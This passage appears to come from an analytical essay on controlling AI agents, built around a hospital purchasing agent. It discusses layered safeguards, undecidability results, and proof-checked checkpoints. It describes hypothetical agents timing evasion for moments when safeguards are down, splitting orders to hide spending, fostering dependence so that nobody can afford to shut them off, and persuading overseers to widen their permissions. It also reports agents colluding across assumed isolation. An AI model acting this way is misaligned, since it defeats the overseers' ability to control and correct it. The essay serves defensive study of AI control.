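The common cause makes the chance of total failure about 2,000 times the figure from simple multiplication. Doubling the number of layers then reduces the risk by almost nothing, whereas halving the chance of the common cause halves it. A designer who has a few decent layers should therefore usually spend any further money on finding out what could make them fail together.

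Repeated attempts also make evasion more likely. If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 100,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). A purchasing agent that placed 300 orders a day and attempted evasion with each one would make 100,000 attempts in eleven months. A thousand copies working at the same rate in a thousand hospitals would make that many in about eight hours.

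The effect of repeated attempts depends on the common cause. If a password has a one-in-fifty chance of leaking each day, the probability of at least one leak over fifty days is about 64%. A design flaw is either present from the start or not, so further attempts don't raise the 2% probability that it exists. But if it does exist, the agent can make as many attempts as it likes to find it.

These figures assume that nothing happens after a failed attempt. Suppose overseers notice one failed attempt in a hundred and shut the agent down permanently when they do. The agent will then make about a hundred attempts on average before they stop it, and its chance of ever succeeding against the five independent layers falls to about one in 1,000. Noticing even a small share of failures can therefore help more than adding another layer. Many organisations waste this advantage because an attack that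 a safeguard has stopped doesn't seem urgent.

### An agent that chooses its moment

Failure rates like one in ten usually describe the chance that a safeguard fails at a random moment. A valve's failure isn't timed to coincide with a broken alarm, but an adversary can wait until the alarm is broken before acting, so the same rates don't give the adversary's chance of success.

Suppose each of the five layers is down for one minute in ten, at random and independently of the others. All five are then down together for one minute in 100,000, or about once every ten weeks. An agent that acted at a random moment would almost certainly fail. But if it could see which layers were working, it could wait for that minute and be certain to succeed, so the odds would only determine how long it had to wait.

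The agent may not need all five layers to be down at once. If it can get past one layer and keep that progress while it waits for the next to go down, then on average it will wait ten minutes for each layer and get past all five in under an hour.

Real layers also tend to be weak at the same times. On Christmas night, the purchasing manager is at home, her deputy is covering three departments, the auditor isn't due until January, and the hospital staff need supplies too badly to ask many questions. Each layer may have a good record over the year, but the agent can save its unusual orders for that night. It can also choose a method that exploits a weakness the layers share. If one reviewer accepts a well-written justification without checking the stockroom, a second reviewer with the same training and workload will probably accept it too.

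Designers can take away some of this choice by hiding the state of the layers from the agent, making any partial success expire before the agent can build on it, and choosing at random what to check. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on a confined AI that only answers questions, recommends waiting until the AI has answered and then testing a random selection of its answers, so that it cannot behave well on the tests and badly elsewhere. However, this method catches only errors that the testers can recognise, and one lie may be enough if the AI tells it at the right moment.

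### What the layers have in common

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how many weaknesses are shared by the techniques that developers use, or might use, to train safe AI. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Five of the techniques are enough to see the pattern:

- In human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
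- In AI feedback, a model does the rating by reference to written principles.
- In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor teaches a more capable system.
- In debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- In representation engineering, researchers find internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
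|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| The system learns early on to fake good behaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe | At risk |
| AI systems collude | Safe | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to other areas | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
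| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |

The first three techniques cost little and fit the way developers already train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer who used all three would therefore get much less protection than if the techniques failed independently. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last of the seven weaknesses clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art general system.

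They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about each technique, not experiments. Some of their verdicts are open to dispute. For example, they say in the text that iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for AI systems to solve, may be prone to deception and collusion, but in their table they mark it as prone to neither. They also count weaknesses without estimating how likely each is, so readers cannot derive a value for *c* from the table.

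Dung and Mai look only at techniques that shape a system's goals. They leave out monitoring and legal controls, which they consider promising because these work so differently. A regime that combines a network barrier, a human approver and a regulator should share fewer weaknesses than three ways of training the same model. The hospital could still usefully draw up its own table. If the manager, the auditor and the regulator's inspector all rely on records from the same ordering software, one falsified record could mislead all three. The network barrier would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the records. The people who run the layers may be another shared weakness.

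Two incidents in 2026 show that assumed separations can fail. In July, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another made contact, worked together and attacked another company, Hugging Face, as the AI evaluation group METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In separate tests, Claude models gained access to real outside systems because the testers had wrongly assumed that the models were isolated, according to a September report by Anthropic, which develops Claude.

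When many agents share what they learn, one agent's failed attempt improves the next one's chances, so treating the attempts as independent understates the danger. People also often relax other safeguards because they believe that a barrier is in place. The regime then depends on a single layer, even if it was designed with several.

The obvious remedy is to vary the layers. The paper on question-answering AI suggests putting the same question to several slightly different systems that cannot communicate. To deceive the questioner, they would all have to choose the same lie, which is unlikely if their motives differ and they don't know one another's. Copies of one model would provide much less protection, since they might choose the same lie without communicating. The paper also favors "dumb" physical precautions over sophisticated ones. An AI might get through an advanced electronic lock,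 but without limbs it can't break down a wall. A wall and a lock are also unlikely to fail for the same reason, and multiplying their failure probabilities requires that kind of independence.

### How long systems stay below Y

The defender's third premise seems to be true at present. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal report, which they found far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

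If they are right, the low risk is not much evidence that layers work, because systems below X would be safe without constraints. The distance that constraints add between X and Y matters only once systems are capable enough to pass X, and designers need to have got the constraints right by then.

Added layers may make evasion too difficult for only a short time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. On METR's tasks, most of which involve software, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If a regime could hold any system up to a hundred times as capable as today's on this scale, systems would reach that limit in about two years at the current rate. Raising the limit tenfold would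 add only about one more year.

The length of the software tasks a system can complete doesn't measure its ability to evade a regime, and growth in that length doesn't weaken a barrier the system cannot physically pass. But the calculation does show how much systems can improve while a set of constraints stays fixed. The defender compares Y with the ability of early systems, but systems stay at that level only for a while, and some layers, especially laws and technical standards, take years to change.

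AI may also be shortening that period by helping to build its successors. The defender thinks a sudden leap to superintelligence is unlikely and says constraints could forbid a system from improving itself. By November 2026, however, developers were already using AI to speed up their research, so a ban on a system improving itself would not cover the most important route. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks progress at Anthropic has reached what the company's policy calls dramatic acceleration, meaning that it is twice as fast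 as in any sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A temporary margin is still worth having if people use the time. Carlsmith hopes for a period in which AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, given the controls around them, but strong enough to improve those controls greatly. On this view, early layers only have to contain the systems that help people prepare for a superintelligence, but people have to finish preparing before the margin runs out.

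### What the layers cost

In a 1993 essay on superhuman AI, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to be effective would produce a machine clearly less able than an unrestrained one, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machine. If he was right, developers are least likely to keep the constraints that make evasion hardest.

Readers made a similar objection to the paperclip example. A machine that considers only the next minute is unlikely to seize power, but it will also be bad at long-term planning. A machine that takes on only small goals cannot solve a problem that nobody knows how to divide into small parts. Planning and solving large problems are among the main reasons to want a very capable AI, so these limits would remove much of its value.

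The defender replied that not every constraint has to suit every task, and that each task will allow some constraints that greatly reduce the risk. Even a generous limit can help. Without a cap, a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible could in principle use all the matter in the universe. A cap of a trillion removes nearly all of what it could gain by taking over, and its owner would lose nothing, since a trillion paperclips would already flood the market. A time limit of a hundred years would have a similar effect. The defender also thought that most developers would accept constraints that weren't too burdensome, because even a company that doesn't believe in AI takeover has to worry about lawsuits and regulators.

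The reply works well for tasks with a natural limit. The hospital loses nothing by telling the agent to fill the stockrooms to a stated level and then stop. It works less well for open-ended tasks, such as running a company or finding new medicines, where nobody knows how much is enough. A machine that tries to maximise its chance of reaching a cap also still has some reason to seek power. The defender can respond by asking for success with a stated probability, such as 95%, so that the machine has no use for further certainty. Both remedies are instructions about goals, and they help only if training instils them correctly.

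Lawsuits and regulators probably do persuade companies to prevent the kinds of accident that happen every year. But a layer against a rare catastrophe looks like a pure expense in every year without one. Dung and Mai call what developers give up to make a system safe a "safety tax", and note that the higher the tax, the more reason developers have to avoid it. For example, limiting everyone to the AI of 2010 would be perfectly safe, but few developers would agree to it. In their table, the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses are iterated amplification and a proposed AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. These two also have the safety taxes most likely to put developers off. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to bear the tax than companies in a race.

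Independent layers also slow the regime down, because their mistakes add up. If each of five layers wrongly refuses 5% of harmless orders, and they make these mistakes independently, 23% of harmless orders will meet at least one refusal. With ten layers the figure is 40%. Similar layers would obstruct the hospital less, because they would tend to refuse the same harmless orders, but they would also protect it less, because they would tend to miss the same harmful ones.

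Some layers don't involve this trade-off. The hospital can remove a network connection the agent never needed, or the agent's power to edit its own audit records, without hindering its work. The hospital should start with layers like these, which block steps needed for evasion but not for honest purchasing. Each later layer will tend to interfere more with the agent's ordinary work, and at some point the hospital would do better to hire another human buyer.

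## What mathematical results show about containment

Layered controls can make evasion unlikely, but a hospital or a government would rather have a guarantee where the harm would be irreversible. Some computer scientists have proved theorems that seem to rule out such a guarantee for any sufficiently powerful system, while others have designed checkpoints that they say provide one. Both can be right, because the theorems concern a checker that must judge every possible program, which the checkpoints don't try to do.

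### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops, while one that prints every whole number in turn never does. It is often hard to tell whether a program will stop. For example, a program only a few lines long can try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* larger than 2, and stop if it finds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no such numbers exist, so the program runs forever, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Running the program would not have settled the question, because a program that hasn't stopped after a century might still stop the next day.

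The halting problem is to find one method that works for every case. The method would be a checker that takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always gives the right answer about whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can build such a checker. Suppose somebody had one. She could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and follows three steps:

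1. Run the checker to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
2. If the checker's answer is "it stops", go into an endless loop.
3. If the checker's answer is "it runs forever", stop.

Now she gives Contrary its own text. Contrary loops forever if the checker outputs that it stops, and stops if the checker outputs that it runs forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

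### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to argue that total containment is impossible. They define containment as having a control strategy that stops a superintelligence from acting when there is reason to predict it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm-checker, which decides whether running a given program on a given input would harm anyone.

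The proof starts with any program *T* and any input *I*. Somebody writes a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, so that the calculation itself can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful, such as canceling all of the hospital's insulin orders. The new program is harmful if *T* stops on *I* and harmless if *T* runs forever, because it reaches the harmful act only after *T* stops.

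You could therefore find out whether *T* stops by building the new program around it and giving the new program to the harm-checker, without running it. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Because no algorithm can do that, a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. Whether it does harm may then depend on whether some arbitrary calculation ever finishes.

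This assumption has little to do with intelligence. An ordinary laptop can also run any program until it runs out of memory, and it would meet the assumption if connected to the hospital's ordering system. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. They write that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that starts a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without incident. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on how capable and adaptable the machine would be, not on the theorem.

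### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns a procedure that must work for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI cannot be contained, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs.

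The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss, shows how far people can get by working case by case. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unsolved, since they seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and had a computer check the proof. The result is encouraging, but it took decades of work on programs far simpler than any AI model.

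Designers can also avoid the difficulty by building systems that are easy to check. CSER points out that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The purchasing agent has to read stock levels, compare prices and fill in orders, and it can do all of this without running software from a supplier. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change are too broad for restricted machines. CSER answers that these problems aren't arbitrary either, so solving them doesn't require a machine that can run any program. CSER is right about the mathematics, but in practice AI agents routinely write and run their own programs, and a ban would make them less capable.

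*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) recommends building systems only from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve safety, and limiting every system's running time. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops. However, an agent usually runs such a network in a loop, feeding each result into the next step, and the loop may never end. Adding a counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps guarantees that the agent stops.

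If a program must stop within a set time and its input has a limited length, testing every input is possible in principle. But a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of plain text, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, or roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ as a manageable scale. A billion computers, each checking a billion cases a second, could check that many in two weeks. A time limit also applies only to the program, not to its consequences. An order that takes a second to place may harm a patient a month later.

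In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that such limits let an operator check only one fixed system at a time. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This is again a result about all systems and all modifications. An operator can still stop the agent after every change and check the new version before it resumes. The lost time is a real sacrifice, as Gumbau Mezquita says, particularly for an agent that improves itself often. He also accepts that no theorem can show in advance whether a particular system will ever go wrong.

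### A gate that refuses what it cannot verify

The checker shown to be impossible must answer every time and always be right. A gate doesn't have to determine whether every action is safe. It allows an action only after verifying that the action is safe, and refuses everything else. If the verification method is sound, the gate never allows a harmful action, and its only mistakes are refusals of harmless ones.

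Alfonseca and colleagues write that the error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small, never zero. That is true of the total error rate, but designers can arrange for every error to be a refusal. In IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Alfonseca's co-author Iyad Rahwan worries that people might not know whether a containment program was still analysing a threat or had stopped in order to contain it. A deadline solves this, because the gate can refuse any action that it hasn't verified within, say, a minute.

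Refusing every order the gate can't verify can block many harmless ones. Suppose the purchasing agent proposes 1,000 orders a day, of which 10 would do harm, and the gate can verify 700 of the 990 harmless ones. It then blocks all 10 harmful orders along with 290 harmless ones. The hospital could send the 300 refused orders to the purchasing manager, but reviewing them at two minutes each would take her ten hours a day, and the hospital would again be relying on a tired person's judgement.

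The gate would also refuse some kinds of action more often than others. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a gate of this kind blocks legitimate actions whose safety proofs are too complicated. An order for an unfamiliar drug during an outbreak is harder to verify than the usual order of dressings, yet unusual problems are a large part of the reason for having a capable agent.

Refusing can also be dangerous. Melo and colleagues would have the gate replace each rejected output with a default that it approves. The obvious default for the purchasing agent is to order nothing. Ordering nothing is harmless on most days, but it could kill somebody if the hospital is about to run out of insulin.

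### Ashby's law and the lock

Another mathematical result seems to show that a simple controller cannot control a complicated system. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) describes a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator tries to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible.

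| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | x |
| 2 | x | w |
| 3 | y | z |
| 4 | z | y |

Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. Here the regulator can get outcome w from the first two rows by choosing A for the first and B for the second. Each column contains only one w, so the third row must produce a different outcome. Over all four rows, the regulator cannot get fewer than two different outcomes.

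The same reasoning works for any table of this kind. If the regulator has 16 responses, each outcome can appear at most 16 times, once in each column, so it can cover at most 16 disturbances. With 1,024 distinct disturbances, there will be at least 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 different outcomes. The regulator would need 1,024 responses to hold everything to a single outcome. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of distinct possibilities. When variety is measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction, and 10 bits of disturbance minus 4 bits of response leaves at least 6 bits of outcome.

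One plausible but inconclusive argument is that less capable overseers must fail because an advanced AI could do far more things than they have responses for, so they could not keep all the results within bounds.

This argument fails for the lock on the hospital's drug store. The lock has no intelligence and responds the same way to everyone who tries the door without a key, whether a confused visitor or a brilliant thief. The door nearly always stays shut, so the same outcome appears many times in the column for that response, which Ashby's assumption rules out.

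Ashby knew of such cases. One of his examples is a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of bites and blows to almost nothing. He also gives a version of the law for tables in which each outcome appears *k* times in a column. In that version, the minimum number of outcomes is divided by *k*. If each outcome appears 64 times, 16 responses can be enough to reduce 1,024 disturbances to one outcome. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* therefore rejects the popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, but it finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

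A lock reduces the number of things an intruder can do. If barriers cut the purchasing agent's possible actions from 1,024 to 16, a manager with 16 responses could have one for each. This is a good reason to put barriers in place before relying on human overseers. A more capable agent is still more likely to find a gap in the barriers that the designers missed, but that doesn't follow from Ashby's arithmetic.

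The law also counts outcomes without distinguishing good ones from bad. The hospital would be worse off with a single outcome, if that was an empty stockroom, than with 64 that differed only in the brand of gloves.

A broader claim that control is impossible has a similar problem. In *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, an online discussion of the writer Forrest Landry's arguments, one participant maintains that even a superintelligence could not control its own effects on the world, because it could sense and process only a tiny fraction of them and small errors might grow into large ones. But control requires tracking only the effects that could push something important out of its safe range. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without tracking any air molecules. The large number of untracked effects does not show that enough of them could push something important out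 of its safe range to make control impossible.

### Forcing every action through a checkpoint

The purchasing agent's network barrier lets it act on the world only through the ordering system. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) proposes making this a principle for all AI agents. He argues that every system has one boundary around what it can do and another around what its rules cover, and that in most AI systems different teams draw the two separately. As a result, some of the system's abilities have no rule, and some rules apply to abilities it doesn't have. For example, a filter on outgoing email doesn't stop information from leaving through a web browser.

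Adding more filters won't necessarily close the gap. McCann relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which generalises the halting problem. Under this theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs comply with the hospital's rules and others don't, so no tool can read an arbitrary program and always determine whether it will comply.

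McCann's solution is to separate computing from acting. The agent's program can run any calculation, but it has no commands for sending, buying or deleting anything. It can only produce a request in a fixed format, which a single checkpoint carries out or refuses. A purchasing agent, for example, would fill in a form with the product, quantity, price and supplier. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this check, because the checkpoint only compares the completed form with the agent's permissions and doesn't need to predict what the program will do.

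A companion paper contains 454 machine-checked theorems about the design, including one that every effect a program can express goes through the checkpoint. The check also seems to add very little time, since a typical step in McCann's measurements took about a quarter of a millisecond with or without it. However, developers have to build the system around the checkpoint from the start rather than add it to an existing agent, and most current agent software mixes computing with acting.

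The checkpoint is guaranteed to enforce its policy, whatever that policy is. As McCann writes, a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". If the hospital's policy allows any order below £5,000, the checkpoint will correctly approve all three of the agent's orders for dressings. The hospital could have the checkpoint compare the month's total with a limit, which is also a simple check. A rule against anything that endangers patients is much harder to enforce, because nothing on the form shows whether an order would endanger them.

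The design also doesn't address how the agent's output influences the people who read it. McCann treats the content of a model's output as a separate problem that needs other methods. The checkpoint can verify that the agent has permission to send the director a report, but not that the report is honest. If the report persuades her to raise the spending limit, the checkpoint will enforce the new limit.

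### Provable contracts

For rules that need more than a simple comparison, the agent itself could do the hard part, which is proving that its action complies. Omohundro proposes this in *Regulating AGI*, using what he and the physicist Max Tegmark call provable contracts. People write the rules in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agent submits its proposed action with the proof, and a program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

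This works because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Omohundro mentions a 708-line checker for one formal language. People can examine a program that short thoroughly, and it can check proofs that no human could have found. An invalid proof fails at some step, however clever or dishonest the agent that wrote it.

Proof-checking also answers one of Gumbau Mezquita's arguments. He maintains that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a serious problem if the supervisor has to understand the agent. A proof-checker doesn't have to, so the chain of supervisors can end with a small program that people can inspect. The drawback, as with every such gate, is that the agent cannot carry out a safe action unless it finds a proof.

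Omohundro thinks that human approvers are too slow to control a very capable AI, and that it could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He would rather have people write the contracts and machines do the checking. The contracts could also govern dealings between several AI systems and people, such as auctions and negotiations. But he thinks AI cannot be regulated at all without secure computers, because an agent that could alter the checker, or the machine the checker runs on, would not need a proof.

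When Omohundro wrote, AI systems were only beginning to produce such proofs. That obstacle has shrunk quickly. In 2026, work by Anthropic and the company Axiom Math showed that AI can produce machine-checked proofs cheaply.

### Choosing what to prove

To prove that an order is safe for patients, the hospital would first have to write down what "safe" means, and faster proving doesn't make that much easier. Nobody has a definition comparable to the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line and which mathematicians have agreed on for centuries. Omohundro expects AI to help by translating manuals and textbooks into formal language, but he also thinks the work will take enormous effort.

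A translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) had GPT-4 translate four legal statements from English into a formal language. Three of the translations ran and looked correct but stated the wrong rule. Two put an obligation on the wrong people, and the third used the wrong geometry to measure a distance. GPT-4 is an old model and four statements are a tiny sample, so newer systems may well do much better. But a proof-checker would not have caught any of these mistakes, because it checks only whether an action complies with the translated rule, not whether the translation is right.

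Even a well-written rule refers to things outside the computer. Suppose the contract requires every glove order to have a valid safety certificate. The agent proves that the certificate is in the database and hasn't expired, and the checker accepts the proof. If the factory forged the certificate, the proof is still valid even though the gloves tear. The hospital could add the factory's inspection records to the contract, but then it would be relying on the inspectors. Wiles notes a similar limit in tax software, which calculates reliably because its inputs are mostly numbers. Illegal results come mostly from how people sort real events into accounting categories before the calculation begins.

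Proofs about software also depend on assumptions about the physical computer that runs it. Omohundro describes memory chips in which certain patterns of access can flip stored bits that the program never touched. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents would not hold for that machine, even if the mathematics were correct. Once engineers know about the flaw, they can add it to their model and prove that their software avoids the dangerous patterns.

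Proof is therefore most useful for the parts of a regime that exist entirely in software. The hospital could prove that its ordering program has no bug that lets through unapproved orders above the limit, and that the agent has no command for editing its own audit records. Both proofs are worth having because software bugs are among the most likely ways for a barrier to fail. The hospital could also prove that only its administrator can change the limit, but that proof would still hold if the agent had persuaded the administrator to raise it.

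## The people who operate the controls

The control regime includes the purchasing manager, the auditor, the director and the administrator who can raise the purchasing agent's spending limit. Their jobs give them authority over the agent, including the authority to stop it. They have effective control only if they can use that authority before the harm is done.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when safety depends on people stepping in, those people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop or limit the activity. Authority doesn't supply any of these. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats authority as one part of an overseer's ability to act, along with skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. Even someone who has all of these may find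 that the downsides of stepping in are too great.

It is easier for the law to give people authority over an AI system than to ensure that they can control it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and halt them with a "stop" button or something similar. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act doesn't clearly require the organisations using these systems to put the oversight measures into practice. The EU has also delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

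### From ten requests to ten thousand

If the purchasing agent sends the manager ten requests a day and she spends two minutes on each, the reviews take twenty minutes, and she has time to ring a ward and ask why it needs so many dressings. At 240 requests a day, the reviews fill an eight-hour shift. At 10,000, she would have to decide each one in under three seconds to finish in the same shift.

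The hospital's reviewer still has the authority to refuse any order, but she no longer has time to think or look anything up, so she has lost most of her information. The hospital could restore that time by hiring 41 more reviewers, but three parts of a split order might then go to three different reviewers.

People stop checking approval prompts carefully long before the 10,000th. Anthropic tested this with Claude Code, its programming agent, which asks users to approve commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the usual prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

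The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a hospital manager would be. Anthropic also had a reason to make prompts look bad, since it was replacing them with an automated check. But neither of these easily explains the decline within sessions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point by comparing a reviewer who gets five requests a day and reads each carefully with one who gets five hundred and approves a malicious one out of habit. Each extra request takes attention from the others, so an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks only about unusual orders.

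More time won't help if the request leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involved both.)

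The hospital's manager has a similar problem if a request for £6,000 of dressings doesn't mention the £14,000 of dressings that the agent has already bought in small orders. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links a request to earlier actions and shows what they add up to. This would expose split orders if the software recognised them as related.

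Her review must also come before the harm. If an agent asks for her approval only after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) classes the exchange as notification rather than control.

### A system nobody can afford to stop

An overseer with plenty of time and perfect information may still have no workable way to stop the system. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that, like the hospital that had let its buyers go, keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to carry on without it.

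The hospital's director will stop the agent only if she expects leaving it on to do more harm than turning it off. In the first year, the hospital still has six human buyers, and a week without the agent costs perhaps £3,000 in overtime, so she would stop it over one suspicious order of gloves. Five years later the buyers have gone, and a week's stoppage would mean cancelled operations and a loss of £400,000. Although the off switch still works as well as before, she will now tolerate almost any misconduct that she expects to cost less than that.

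The agent doesn't have to do anything to cause this. But if it sought to keep operating, it would have a reason to encourage the hospital's dependence, for example by advising the director not to replace buyers who retire.

Sienicki and Sienicki suggest independent fallback systems, staff who keep the necessary skills, and tested procedures. The hospital could buy its supplies without the agent for one day a month, much as it tests its emergency generator. These drills would cost money, and a busy manager would be tempted to postpone them. But the director would learn from them how long the hospital could last without the agent, which is a much better measure of her control than whether the switch works.

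### Kill switches and rollbacks

Two common emergency measures are the kill switch, which shuts a system down when certain events occur, and the rollback, which returns it to an earlier state. Gardhouse and colleagues explain why both may fail with AI agents. Someone has to foresee the events that should trigger a kill switch, and this is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a known safe state to return to, and an agent's irreversible actions may mean that no such state exists.

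Suppose the hospital's kill switch shuts the agent down if it spends more than £50,000 in a day. The switch won't stop the agent from spending £4,000 on gloves that tear. The hospital could add a trigger for any unusual pattern of orders, which would catch some unforeseen problems, but it would also shut the agent down in an epidemic, when unusual orders are necessary. A person can press the switch for a reason nobody listed, but only if she notices the problem.

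Overseers could also reverse the default, so that the agent stops every evening unless somebody renews its permission to run. Nobody would have to foresee what should trigger a shutdown, and overseers who were merely uneasy could stop the agent by not renewing. But the renewal could become one more prompt that people approve without reading.

A rollback can restore the agent's records but can't reverse everything the agent has done. The hospital can restore Monday's copy of the ordering database in minutes, but this won't recover money already spent or undo an infection from a torn glove. Monday's copy is also safe only if the trouble began after Monday. If the agent has been recording false certificates since March, the restored database will contain them too.

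Halting an agent can itself leave things in an unsafe state. If the agent stops after cancelling one supply contract and before signing the next, the hospital has no supplier. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. For example, suppliers' software will keep filling the agent's standing orders after the hospital switches the agent off.

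Designers can reduce most of these problems beforehand. The hospital could insist on orders it can cancel, hold each payment for a week, and require the agent to sign a new contract before ending an old one. Rollbacks are then useful because the agent's permissions keep most of its actions reversible.

### Who grants new permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research give three rules for deciding what an AI system may do:

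- Restrict its permissions to the minimum it needs for its task, which security engineers call the principle of least privilege.
- Weigh the benefits and risks of wider permissions against those of the reduced human oversight that comes with them.
- Allow for the possibility that a highly capable system will manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more.

The warning about manipulation affects how people should apply the other two rules. When the agent requests a £50,000 limit, the director should consider whether it needs one and weigh the benefits against the lost oversight. But if she relies on the agent's own figures, she could follow both rules conscientiously and still be manipulated into approving the limit.

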